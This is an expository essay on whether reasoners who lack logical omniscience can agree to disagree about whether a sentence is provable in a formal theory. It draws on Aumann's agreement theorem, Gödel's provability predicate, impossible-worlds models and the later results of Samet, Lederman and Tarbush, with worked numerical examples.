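# Can reasoners with limited logical knowledge agree to disagree about what is provable?

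## What does it mean to agree to disagree about whether a sentence is provable?

In game theory, two people *agree to disagree* about a claim when they give it different probabilities and those probabilities are common knowledge between them, meaning that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that ideally rational people who start from the same probabilities can never be in that position, even if they have since learned different things. The everyday sense of the phrase is broader and also covers people who stop arguing before they have compared their opinions, which may turn out to be the same.

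Aumann's ideal people never overlook a consequence of what they know. This idealisation does little harm when the claim is about tomorrow's weather, but a great deal when the claim is that a mathematical sentence has a proof, because whether a proof exists is already a consequence of rules that anyone can read. Real mathematicians, like anyone else with finite time, can be unsure whether a proof exists and can differ about how likely it is. Whether they can knowingly keep disagreeing is a question that falls between the theory of agreement, the study of uncertainty about logic, and proof theory. Answering it requires exact definitions of "provable" and "agree to disagree".

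### Theories, proofs and the search for proofs

A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a handful of axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Induction is actually infinitely many axioms, one for each formula that could express the property, but a machine can still check whether a given sentence is one of them. A formal system must have an algorithm that decides what counts as an axiom, according to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. From here on, T stands for any such theory that is at least as strong as PA and consistent, meaning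 that no sentence and its negation both have proofs in it.

A proof in T is a finite list of formulas. Each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and the last line is the sentence proved. "T proves S" means that S has a proof in T. Checking a proof is mechanical, so two people who distrust each other about everything else can check the same proof and get the same result.

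If S has a proof, a searcher can find it in finite time by writing out every string of symbols, shortest first, and checking each one. If S has no proof, the search runs for ever, and the searcher never learns that it will. Looking for a proof of not-S at the same time, and stopping when either proof turns up, would settle every question if T always proved one or the other. But by Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, every theory like T has sentences that it neither proves nor refutes. So a sentence can be provable, refutable (its negation has a proof) or *independent* (neither).

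A machine can list the theorems of T one after another, but no machine can decide, for an arbitrary sentence, whether it will ever appear on the list. So there is no computable limit on how long the shortest proof of a sentence might be. If there were, one could decide whether the sentence is provable by checking every string up to that length. However long someone has searched for a proof without success, they have no general way to be certain that none exists.

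Goodstein's theorem is a good example of independence because nobody devised it to be independent. It concerns sequences that start with a number written in powers of 2, exponents included. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the next changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3 gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4 gives a sequence that rises for more steps than anyone could work through. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, using methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove it. PA does not refute it either, provided that PA proves only truths about numbers, as almost everyone believes.

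### "Has a proof" as a claim about numbers

Gödel found a way to turn the claim that S has a proof in T into a claim of arithmetic. He gave each symbol a number and combined these numbers into a code number for each formula, and then for each list of formulas. Checking a proof becomes a calculation with code numbers. Because that calculation is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) such that T proves Prf(n, code of S) if the number n codes a proof of S, and refutes it if n does not.

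Adding "there is a number x such that" in front gives an arithmetical sentence, written Prov(S), that is true exactly when S has a proof in T. It has the form "some search succeeds", which logicians call Sigma-1. A theory is *Sigma-1 sound* if it never proves a false Sigma-1 sentence, so if such a theory proves Prov(S), then S has a proof in T.

If S has a proof, then T also proves Prov(S), since the proof is the number that the search was looking for. But if S has no proof, then not-Prov(S) is true and T need not prove it. For example, Con(T), the sentence not-Prov(0=1), is true exactly when T is consistent, but T does not prove it if T is consistent (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem).

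The claim that S is provable in a theory T is easily confused with the claims that S is true and that S is provable in some other theory. Goodstein's theorem is true, but PA does not prove it. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of the usual axioms of set theory, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no indication whether it is true, false or perhaps neither. Two set theorists can therefore agree that the usual axioms do not prove it and still disagree about whether it is true. Provability is also always relative to a theory. Any sentence that T does not prove is trivially provable in the theory that adds it to T as an axiom.

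The claim that S is provable in T also differs from the claim that somebody will prove S by 2050, which depends on funding, fashion and luck. S may have only long proofs in T, so that nobody ever writes one down. Or somebody may prove S by 2050 using methods that T lacks, as Goodstein did in 1944 with a sentence that PA cannot prove. Neither claim implies the other, so a forecaster can consistently give 80% to "provable in PA" and 5% to "proved by 2050".

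The relevant disagreement is about Prov(S). Ann thinks S very probably has a proof in T, Bob thinks it probably does not, and both mean the same T.

### Common knowledge and Aumann's theorem

A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they give it. If Ann's credence in Prov(S) is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.2, they disagree. They agree to disagree if these two credences are also common knowledge.

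Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing the same fact. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates this with a puzzle about muddy children (Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*), which works even with two children. Both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own, so each knows that at least one forehead is muddy. If a teacher repeatedly asks whether they know if their own foreheads are muddy, they will always answer no. Now the teacher announces that at least one forehead is muddy, which both already knew, and asks twice more. The first time, both still say no. Each can then reason that if her own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and answered yes. So the second time, both say yes. The announcement makes a difference because, before it, neither child could be sure that the other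 knew there was any mud.

Aumann's model starts from a set of *states*, each of them a full description of the relevant facts, exactly one of which is actual. An *event* is a set of states. For example, "it rains" is the set of states in which it rains. A *common prior* is a single probability distribution p over the states, which all the agents share before their information differs. Each agent has an *information partition*, which divides the states into non-overlapping cells, and the agent learns only which cell contains the actual state. In a game theory textbook, Bonanno (2015) says that an agent knows an event when it holds in every state in that cell, since those are the states the agent cannot rule out.

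In Aaronson's example, a stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Ann learns the stranger's sex and Bob learns the stranger's age. If the stranger is an old woman, Ann's cell is {old woman, young woman} and Bob's is {old woman, old man}. Ann's credence that the stranger is a woman is then 1 and Bob's is 1/2, though neither has made a mistake. But Bob does not know Ann's credence, since it would be 0 if the stranger were an old man.

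The model also lets us work out what is common knowledge. We start from the actual state and add every state that Ann cannot rule out there, then every state that Bob could not rule out in any of those, and keep alternating between Ann and Bob until no new states are added. The resulting set, M, is made up of whole cells of Ann's partition, and also of whole cells of Bob's. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains all of M. In the example of the stranger, M is all four states, so the only common knowledge between Ann and Bob is the set-up itself.

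Now suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's credence in some event A is a and that Bob's is b. The proof that a = b takes a few lines. Since Ann's figure is common knowledge, it is the same everywhere in M, so every one of her cells inside M yields it. For each such cell P,

p(A and P) = a × p(P).

Add these equations up over all her cells in M. The cells do not overlap and together they make up M, so

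p(A and M) = a × p(M).

That makes a equal to p(A and M)/p(M), the prior probability of A given M. Bob's cells also make up M, so the same sum over them gives b the same value, and a = b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives the finite version in full. The idea is that an average of equal numbers is that number. If Ann would hold credence a in each of her cells in M, she would also hold a if she knew only M. Bob would hold the same credence as Ann if he too knew only M. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because he thought the mathematics trivial, given the framework.

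Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree, as Aumann shows with four equally likely states, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The event A is {1, 4}, and the actual state is 1. Ann's credence in A is therefore 1/2, and Bob's is 1/3. Ann knows Bob's credence because both of the states she thinks possible lie in his larger cell, and Bob knows hers because it is 1/2 in either of her cells. But Bob does not know that Ann knows his credence, because he cannot rule out state 3, in which she would be unable to tell whether it was 1/3 or 1. The theorem therefore does not apply.

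The result requires the agents to be honest and rational, and Aaronson adds that this too must be common knowledge. They must also share a prior. Aumann defends this assumption by citing John Harsanyi's view that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. On that view, any difference of opinion comes from a difference in evidence, so agents can learn about each other's evidence from their opinions. In Aumann's illustration, two people who think every bias of a coin equally likely each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

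Aumann knew that people who respect one another still disagree. One explanation he considered is that each may suspect the other of errors in calculating, by which he meant systematic biases rather than slips of arithmetic. His agents make neither kind of error. They effortlessly derive the correct credence from their prior and evidence, however hard the calculation.

### Why ideal agents have nothing to dispute

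Let A be the event "S has a proof in T". A proof is a finite string that obeys the rules of T, and whether a string obeys those rules is the same in every state. So if S has a proof, it has one in every state, and A is the set of all states. Every cell of every agent then lies inside A, so by Bonanno's definition every agent knows A in every state. If S has no proof, A is empty and its negation is the set of all states, so every agent knows that S has no proof. Bonanno does not apply his definition to provability, but both results follow from it.

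In every cell, an agent gives the set of all states probability 1 and the empty set probability 0. So Ann and Bob give "S has a proof" the same value, either 1 or 0, and they are right before either has learned anything. Aumann's theorem holds here, but it isn't needed to explain their agreement. They would agree even without common knowledge or a common prior, because any prior gives probability 1 to the set of all states.

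These agents have *logical omniscience*, which means they know every logical consequence of what they know. This follows from the partition model. If event B follows from event A, then every state in A is also in B, so any cell that fits inside A also fits inside B. An agent who knows the axioms of T therefore knows all the theorems, including those whose shortest proofs are too long for any computer to store.

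Ideal agents are certain whether S has a proof, but they can still be unsure whether anyone will prove it by 2050. Whether someone does varies from state to state, and Aumann's theorem applies to it in the ordinary way.

The model's agents have more than logical omniscience. Con(T) does not follow from T's axioms, but if it is true, it is true in every state, so the agents know it too. Letting the states differ over everything the axioms leave open removes this extra knowledge. The agents then know all the theorems of T but may still have a middling credence in Con(T). They can also be uncertain about Prov(S) when S has no proof, since T's theorems do not settle it. But Aumann's proof uses only a prior and two partitions, and these agents have both. If they share a prior and their credences are common knowledge, they must still agree, so they could knowingly disagree only if their priors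 differed.

Even these weaker agents are certain of every provable sentence as soon as they have the axioms, which is true of no actual reasoner. Representing someone who has the axioms but has not yet found the proof requires a different model, such as one with logically impossible states or one in which credences change as the agent computes. How much of Aumann's argument still holds depends on the details of the model.

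### How long a disagreement lasts

Limited reasoners can differ over provability in ways that look alike on any given day and have very different futures.

Ann and Bob are shown the same 40-digit number N, picked at random. Ann looks only at its length and puts the chance that N is prime at about 1 in 90, because roughly one number in 90 of that length is prime. Bob has checked that N is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so he puts the chance at about 1 in 24. Their disagreement is also about provability, because a finite check settles whether N is prime. PA therefore proves "N is prime" if N is prime and refutes it if N is not. A laptop can run the check in a fraction of a second, after which both credences go to 1 or both go to 0. This is a *passing disagreement*, a difference in credence about one sentence that ends once someone has done enough computing.

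Suppose next that a new number arrives every morning, one digit longer than the last. Ann always judges whether it is prime by its length, while Bob always tries dividing it by 2, 3 and 5 first. A computer then settles the question, taking longer as the numbers grow but always finishing. They disagree every day, though each dispute is eventually settled. This is a *recurring disagreement*, an unending series of passing disagreements, each about a new sentence.

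Ann and Bob have not yet agreed to disagree in either case. If Bob told Ann his figure and she trusted him, she would presumably adopt it, since she could guess that he had ruled out some small divisors. However long their figures differ, Ann and Bob agree to disagree only if the figures still differ once they are common knowledge.

A *lasting disagreement* is a difference in credence about one sentence that remains in the limit of unlimited thinking. If S has a proof, people who search for proofs and accept the ones they find will eventually find it, and both their credences in Prov(S) will go to 1. So a lasting disagreement between them about provability has to concern a sentence that has no proof. The simplest candidate is 0=1. Suppose Ann's credence that T proves 0=1 settles at 1% and Bob's at 10%. They search every string of up to a million symbols, then up to a billion, and find no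 proof. Bob can always reply that the shortest proof may be longer still, and since T does not prove Con(T), no theorem of T rules this out.

To stay at 10%, he must assign some of that credence to a proof that he does not expect at any particular length, which is a peculiar way to hold a credence. If he had divided it all among definite lengths for the shortest proof, such as a million symbols or a billion, his credence would sink towards 0 as the search passed each length without finding a proof.

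## Does Aumann's theorem hold for agents who do not know all the consequences of their axioms?

Philosophers and computer scientists have built several models in which someone has the axioms of T but no proof of S, and still has a definite credence that a proof exists. In the model best suited to credences, Aumann's proof works without changes. If the theorem fails for limited reasoners, it is more likely because they violate its other assumptions, which concern what the agents know about themselves and each other.

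### Models of doubt about logic

Ian Hacking proposed an early model in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). The usual rules of probability require credence 1 in every logical truth, and require credences in two incompatible sentences to add up to the credence that one or the other is true. In Hacking's model, Ann must follow the first rule only for logical truths she knows, and the second only for sentences she knows to be incompatible. Until she sees that S follows from the axioms, she can have a middling credence in Prov(S), even if she knows every axiom and rule needed to prove S.

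Einstein found in 1915 that general relativity accounts for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. This raised his confidence in the theory, though all he had learned was a logical fact. To model such cases, Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) adds to the agent's language, for each pair of sentences A and B, a new sentence meaning "A implies B". The agent assigns probabilities to this sentence as if it had no inner structure, except that she must be certain of B if she is certain of both A and "A implies B". So Ann can be 60% confident that the axioms imply S. But she still knows every truth of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), however long.

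In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman describes agents who have credences in only a restricted set of sentences. These credences have to respect only the logical relations that the agents can establish with their resources. If Prov(S) and Prov(R) are equivalent but Ann lacks the resources to prove this, she can give them different credences.

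Computer scientists approached the problem by modelling knowledge rather than probability. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, compares four approaches. The simplest is to list the sentences that the agent knows. In an *algorithmic knowledge* model, the agent knows a sentence if her program answers "Yes" to it. The program can also answer "No" or "?". Ann's program might look for a proof of S for an hour and return "?" if it finds none. In an *awareness model*, the agent knows a sentence if she is aware of it and it is true in every world she considers possible. An *impossible-worlds model* does not require awareness, but it allows worlds where the laws of logic fail. Such a world is a list of sentences that count as true there, and the list can include "S has a proof in T" when S has none, or omit it when S has one.

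Lack of awareness can explain the ignorance of someone who has never thought of S, but not that of Ann, who may have worked on S for weeks. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, makes this point about Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians do not know whether it is true, though they are surely aware of it. Parikh also doubts that computational complexity explains their ignorance, because complexity theory describes how the work grows over an infinite family of questions, and Goldbach's conjecture is one question. Moreover, if the conjecture is true, some sound system has it as an axiom and proves it in one line. This last point has less force against Prov(S), because we have fixed T and an easy proof in another system does not count. But a program with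 the right answer stored in it would settle any single question at once, so Ann is limited by her method rather than by the difficulty of S itself.

In principle, the four approaches are equally powerful, since each can represent an agent who knows exactly the sentences in any given finite list. Halpern and Pucella point out that awareness models can do this only by using an agent who considers no world possible, so that every sentence counts as true in all the worlds she considers. But an agent with credences must consider some world possible, because she has to distribute her credences over worlds, and under that requirement the approaches are no longer equally powerful.

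If we allow impossible worlds, Ann can put 60% probability on worlds where "S has a proof in T" is true and 40% on the rest. We can write Garber's and Gaifman's probabilities in the same form, because a probability function over sentences built with "and", "or" and "not" amounts to a distribution over ways of assigning true and false to the simple sentences. Some of those assignments are logically impossible, and the agent has not yet noticed which.

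The philosopher Robert Stalnaker tries to do without impossible worlds. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) explains his view that someone who seems to doubt a mathematical truth really doubts whether a string of symbols expresses a truth. Whether it does depends on how people use the symbols, which varies between ordinary possible worlds. But this would mean that anyone who knows that the axioms express truths, and that the rules lead only from truths to truths, also knows that every theorem expresses a truth. To avoid this, Stalnaker adds that minds are fragmented. Ann may know the axioms in one fragment of her mind and a rule in another, and never put them together.

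Bjerring and Tang reply that a reasoner who ever has the premises and rules of a proof together in one compartment already knows the conclusion there, however long the proof. Their example of ordinary ignorance is a first-year student who believes the Peano axioms and has no opinion on Fermat's Last Theorem. Their reply implies that she has no opinion because she keeps the axioms in separate compartments, which seems hard to believe.

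### Aumann's proof with impossible worlds

Suppose that Ann and Bob share a prior over a set of worlds, some of them impossible, and that each learns only which cell of a partition contains the actual world. Let A be the set of worlds in which "S has a proof in T" is true. Aumann's proof adds up each agent's credences in A over the cells that make up the smallest event that is common knowledge. This step requires only that the cells do not overlap and that probabilities are additive. The worlds do not have to obey the laws of logic, so Ann and Bob cannot agree to disagree about whether S has a proof in T.

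Two later works on Aumann's theorem come close to this conclusion, though Aumann himself did not consider impossible worlds and Halpern and Pucella's comparison is not about agreement. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman says that agents like Aumann's are logically omniscient if their states are taken to be logically possible, but does not claim this for states that are logically impossible.

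Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, proved an agreement theorem for agents who, he remarks, need no deductive tools and may fail to know tautologies. His states assign true or false to propositions, and the only logical rule is that exactly one of a proposition and its negation is true. All the axioms can therefore be true and a theorem false in the same state. Such a state is an impossible world, though Samet does not call it that.

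Impossible worlds may contain false sentences about what has a proof, but Aumann's argument requires their sentences about who has learned what and who has which credence to be true. In Halpern and Pucella's models, an impossible world can contain any sentence, including false ones about what the agent knows, so an agent can know something without knowing that she knows it, even though the structure of worlds seems to rule this out. If some world falsely contains "Ann's credence is 0.9", Bob could be certain of that sentence when her credence is something else, and Aumann's argument would no longer connect what Bob knows with what Ann thinks.

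A world might also contain both "S has a proof" and "S has no proof". If such worlds have enough prior probability, Ann's credences in the two sentences could add up to 1.2. The theorem applies to each sentence separately, so if Ann's and Bob's credences are common knowledge, Bob's match hers and also add up to 1.2. They then agree, but their shared credences are incoherent.

Impossible worlds also remove less omniscience than they seem to. Ann no longer knows every theorem of T, but she still knows which worlds are in her cell, the prior probability of each, and what fraction of their total probability lies in A. The model therefore assumes that she calculates her own credences perfectly despite her ignorance of arithmetic, which is a mild idealisation when there are only a few worlds.

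### Two tests

Suppose a computer has produced a large collection of sentences, half of which have proofs in T, and picks S from it at random. Ann and Bob both start with credence 1/2 in Prov(S). Each runs a quick test on a different feature of S. Each test passes with probability 0.8 if S is provable and 0.3 if it is not, and the two results are independent given whether S is provable.

There are eight worlds, and the common prior gives them these probabilities:

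| Ann's test | Bob's test | S has a proof | S has no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | 0.320 | 0.045 |
| pass | fail | 0.080 | 0.105 |
| fail | pass | 0.080 | 0.105 |
| fail | fail | 0.020 | 0.245 |

One of the two right-hand columns consists entirely of impossible worlds, because S either has a proof or does not. Neither Ann nor Bob can tell which column it is, so both assign each column a prior probability of one half.

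Ann's test passes, which leaves her with the top two rows and a credence in Prov(S) of 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. Bob's test fails, which leaves him with the second and fourth rows and a credence of 0.10/0.45, or about 0.22. They disagree, but they have not yet agreed to disagree, because neither knows the result of the other's test.

Both announce their credences. Ann could only have said 0.73 or 0.22, so Bob can infer from her 0.73 that her test passed, and she can infer from his 0.22 that his failed. It is now common knowledge that the actual world is in the second row, and both have credence 0.080/0.185, or about 0.43. They end slightly below the 1/2 they started from because a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. A pass is about 2.7 times as likely if S is provable as if it is not, and a failure is 3.5 times as likely if S is not provable as if it is.

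If S has a proof, Ann's credence was closer to the truth before she heard from Bob. The theorem guarantees that their credences will be equal, but not that they will be accurate.

Ann and Bob have treated the result of a computation as they would treat a weather report. This works here because the example keeps all of Aumann's other assumptions, but limited reasoners may not satisfy all of them. Robin Hanson's theorem about agents who make computational errors concerns how far this approach can be extended.

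### Not noticing what one does not know

If a partition describes Ann's information, then whenever she does not know something, she knows that she does not know it. Logicians call this *negative introspection*. Samet shows that negative introspection yields a partition when combined with two other properties: whatever an agent knows is true, and she knows that she knows it (*positive introspection*).

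Suppose Ann has searched so thoroughly that she would have found a proof of S if there were one. In the state where S is provable, she has the proof and rules out the other state. In the state where S is not provable, she has no proof, and if she noticed this, she could conclude that none exists. But if she does not notice that she lacks a proof, she still considers both states possible. The sets of states she considers possible are then {provable} in the first state and {provable, not provable} in the second. These sets overlap without being equal, so they do not form a partition.

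Samet gives a reason to expect negative introspection to fail for any limited reasoner. Suppose Ann can know only sentences below a certain level of complexity. If a sentence is above that limit, she does not know it. The sentence "Ann does not know it" is at least as complex, since it contains the original, so she does not know that either. Positive introspection can still hold under the same limit, provided that "Ann knows that she knows it" is no more complex than "Ann knows it".

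Bounded computation therefore very plausibly breaks negative introspection. But Samet proves that agents who lack negative introspection still cannot agree to disagree, as long as the other two properties hold. He also assumes that everything an agent knows in a state follows from finitely many pieces of information, an assumption that a limited reasoner easily meets.

The proof has to deal with overlapping cells. Without negative introspection, but with the other two properties, every state in a cell P has a cell of its own that lies inside P. Suppose Ann has the same credence a in all her cells, and that one of them, Q, lies inside another, P. Then

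p(A and P) − p(A and Q) = a × (p(P) − p(Q)).

So the part of P outside Q, if it has any prior probability, also gives credence a. Samet cuts up the agent's cells in this way to divide M into non-overlapping pieces that all give a, and the rest of Aumann's proof applies to the pieces.

### Mistaken proofs

Samet also proves a version in which agents can "know" falsehoods, so "know" means something closer to "be certain of". Positive introspection is then enough for the theorem to hold if the agents always consider some state possible and the common prior gives probability zero to every state in which some agent is certain of a falsehood.

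One of Lederman's examples shows that agents can agree to disagree when this last condition fails. There are two states and two agents, whom he calls Yes and Maybe. Yes is certain of the same state whichever is actual, and Maybe considers both possible. Their credences are common knowledge but differ. If the actual state is the one Yes is certain of, neither agent believes anything false, and they disagree only because Maybe allows that Yes might be wrong.

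For example, Bob may have written a 300-page proof of S and be certain that it is correct. He would be just as certain if there were a subtle gap on page 212. Ann knows this about him and is only 80% confident in the proof. Samet's theorem would apply only if the common prior gave zero probability to Bob's being certain of a faulty proof, which anyone who has refereed long proofs would find hard to accept. At least for people, bounded computation violates this assumption as plainly as it violates any other. A program that checks every line mechanically comes much closer to satisfying it. Alternatively, Bob could lower his credence to allow for his own mistakes, and then he would no longer be certain of a falsehood.

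### Not knowing that one knows

Positive introspection is harder to give up. In another of Lederman's examples, Clarisse sees a rectangle from far away and cannot tell apart heights or widths that differ by less than 0.6 cm. She knows that it is one of six equally likely rectangles. Two are in the middle of the range (10.5 × 10.5 cm and 11 × 10.5 cm), and four are extreme (10 × 10, 10 × 11, 11.5 × 10 and 11.5 × 11 cm).

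If the rectangle is 10 × 10, Clarisse cannot rule out 10.5 × 10.5, so her credence that it is extreme is 1/2. The same is true of the other three extreme rectangles, each of which she might confuse with one of the middle ones. If it is 10.5 × 10.5, she cannot rule out 10 × 10, 10 × 11 or 11 × 10.5. Two of the four sizes she considers possible are then extreme, so her credence is again 1/2, as it is if the rectangle is 11 × 10.5. So her credence is 1/2 whatever she sees. Walter, who knows all this but sees nothing, has credence 4/6. Their credences differ even though both are common knowledge.

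Clarisse lacks positive introspection. When the rectangle is 10 × 10, she knows that it is not 11 × 10.5. But for all she knows it is 10.5 × 10.5, in which case she could not rule out 11 × 10.5. Her cells overlap without being nested, so Aumann's addition fails. Adding up her six cells counts each middle rectangle four times and each extreme one only twice, which gives 8 out of 16, or 1/2, instead of the correct 4 out of 6.

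Lederman's full version has two further outcomes, in which the experimenters also show Clarisse a card that narrows the choice to two rectangles. After seeing the card, she knows exactly what she knows and what she does not. Walter's credence becomes 5/8, hers is still 1/2, and they agree to disagree even when she sees the card. So they can agree to disagree without anyone's introspection failing, as long as Walter cannot rule out that Clarisse's has failed.

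It is easy to misjudge how much introspection the theorem needs. According to Lederman's dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, an agreement theorem that the economist John Geanakoplos claimed in 1989 is false as stated. The dissertation offers a correction.

Whether positive introspection fails under bounded computation depends on how the reasoner arrives at a credence. A program that records each theorem it proves can look up its own record, and Samet's argument about complexity suggests that this takes little computation. A mathematician's feeling that S "looks provable" is more like Clarisse's eyesight. The mathematician can be right to rule out that S is hopeless and still be unable to tell how strong her own grounds are. Lederman also mentions a more mundane cause of failure, that people often never ask themselves whether they know something. Since Walter's doubt about Clarisse is enough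 to keep the theorem from applying to them, it probably does not apply to human mathematicians either, even if most of them introspect perfectly well.

### Knowing how the other person thinks

If a property holds in every state of a model, the agents automatically have common knowledge of it. *Uncommon Knowledge* traces this to how standard models treat tautologies. Every agent knows them, so every agent knows that every agent knows them, and so on. In Aumann's model, everyone conditions the same prior in every state, so it is common knowledge that they condition and which prior they condition.

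Lederman shows that the theorem needs both pieces of common knowledge. Suppose there are six equally likely states. Arnheim learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and Diotima learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. Arnheim always conditions correctly, so his credence in the event {1, 6} is always 1/3. In {1, 2}, Diotima also conditions correctly and has credence 1/2. In her other cell she should have credence 1/4, but she mistakenly gives state 6 half of her credence, so her credence in the event is again 1/2. If the actual state is 1, neither has made a mistake, but they agree to disagree at 1/3 and 1/2. If Diotima were reliable in both cells, Arnheim could infer from her credence of 1/2 that she was in {1, 2}. He can't infer this because her mistake would give her the same credence in the other cell.

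This is the assumption that bounded computation threatens most directly, because conditioning is itself a computation. For two tests and one sentence it takes a table with eight entries, but a prior over just 40 sentences that can each be true or false may need more than a trillion. If someone cannot work out whether S is provable, there is no obvious reason to expect her to do calculations of that size perfectly, and other agents don't have much reason to assume that she does. Lederman treats the example as a failure of common knowledge of rationality, since on the views he discusses, agents who commonly know each other to be rational also know that they all condition. The difficulty of conditioning is a reason to doubt that limited reasoners are ever rational in that sense.

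Even agents who condition perfectly can agree to disagree if it is not common knowledge that they have the same prior. Suppose again that there are six states, and that two agents, Evens and Odds, have credences in the event {2, 4, 6}. Evens always has a uniform prior and learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the state, so her credence is always 1/2. Odds learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. In the first three states he also has the uniform prior, which gives him credence 1/3. In the last three he has a different prior, under which state 5 is four times as likely as any other, and his credence is again 1/3. If the actual state is 1, they have the same prior but still agree to disagree, at 1/2 and 1/3. This is possible because Odds cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Evens could not rule out state 4, where their priors differ.

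In another example, Lederman's agents Leo and Ulrich have the same prior as each other in every state, and this is common knowledge. But the prior they share varies from state to state, so they lack common knowledge of which prior it is. They agree to disagree, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2.

Lederman argues that if it can be rational to be uncertain about Goldbach's conjecture, which thinking could in principle settle, it can also be rational to be uncertain about the prior, even if thinking could reveal the right one. Suppose Ann and Bob's common prior is the output of a long program that both have read but neither has run to the end. They can then agree on the program and still be unsure which numbers it produces. In the example of the two tests, Bob could infer from Ann's 0.73 that her test had passed only because he knew that her prior gave a pass probability 0.8 if S was provable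 and 0.3 otherwise. If he had been unsure of those numbers, he might have learned much less from her 0.73. So bounded computation can prevent common knowledge of the prior, though it need not do so when the prior is as simple as a table with eight entries.

Lederman assumes that his agents are logically omniscient, which makes his examples stronger because their disagreement cannot be due to ignorance of logic. His states therefore cannot differ over whether S has a proof. But his calculations do not depend on the states being logically possible, so they still hold if some states are impossible worlds and the disputed event is "S has a proof in T".

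### The sure-thing principle

Limited reasoners might not use conditioning. Ann may feed what she has learned about S into a program, let it run for an hour, and adopt the credence it prints. Tarbush (2011), in *Agreeing to disagree: a syntactic approach*, recounts that Michael Bacharach (1985) and, independently, Jonathan Cave (1983) extended Aumann's theorem to such rules. The rule's output can be anything, such as a credence or an action. If the agents have information partitions, use the same rule, and have common knowledge of each other's results, those results must be equal, provided that the rule obeys the *sure-thing principle*. The principle requires that if the rule gives the same result for each of several mutually exclusive events, it also gives that result for someone who knows only that one of them has occurred.

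The name "sure-thing principle" comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In his example, quoted by Lederman, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats would win, so he buys it without knowing who will win. Lederman gives a counterexample to this style of reasoning, in which the businessman is considering a bet on the election with a bookmaker who charges a small fee. He would bet if he knew who would win, whichever party it was. But he doesn't know, and the odds match his own credences, so the fee makes any bet lose money on average and he should not bet. Lederman leaves open whether the counterexample also works against the formal principle.

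Credences that come from conditioning always obey the formal principle, but those computed in an hour may violate it. Suppose Ann has learned whether a certain lemma is true. Her program tries one line of attack on S if the lemma is true and another if it is false, and in either case it prints 0.9 after an hour. Bob uses the same program but does not know whether the lemma is true, so his program spends half an hour on each line of attack, finishes neither and prints 0.5. All of this can be common knowledge, including both credences, so Ann and Bob can agree to disagree about Prov(S) even though they use the same program.

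Bob's position is unstable. He knows that Ann's program would have printed 0.9 either way, so he could adopt her figure and save himself the hour. The disagreement lasts only because his program uses facts about S but ignores facts about Ann.

Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum (1990) raised a different difficulty. According to Tarbush, they doubted whether the sure-thing principle makes sense when agents have information about each other. In Tarbush's illustration, one person looks at a coin in a box while a second person watches her look. Either the coin shows heads and she knows it, or it shows tails and she knows it. To apply the principle, we have to consider what she would do if she knew only that one of these two states obtained. She would then have to know that she knows which side is up, without knowing which side it is. This does not trouble Lederman, who reads such rules as specifying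 what anyone with certain evidence should believe. On that reading, it does not matter whether a particular person could ever have just that evidence. For Ann's program, though, we need to know what it would actually print, and we may have no way to describe the required input.

Tarbush solves this by letting decisions depend only on what the agents know about ordinary facts, and not on what they know about each other's knowledge. With this restriction he recovers versions of the agreement theorem that still use a sure-thing principle. But he acknowledges that someone who must guess how the coin landed could no longer use the sensible strategy of writing down whatever the person who looked says. Bob's program already works under this restriction, which is why it cannot defer to Ann.

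Another theorem of Tarbush's needs no sure-thing principle. If two agents use the same rule, and it is not common knowledge between them that their information differs, then they cannot agree to disagree. The second condition means that M contains a state in which they have the same information, and there the rule gives both the same result. If their results are common knowledge, each agent's result is constant throughout M, so the two results are equal in the actual state as well.

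This covers many limited reasoners, because the rule can be any program, including a bad one. It does not cover Ann and Bob, because it is common knowledge that she knows about the lemma and he does not. It also would not cover two people who split the search for a proof, one checking strings of odd length and the other strings of even length, because each always knows something about S that the other does not.

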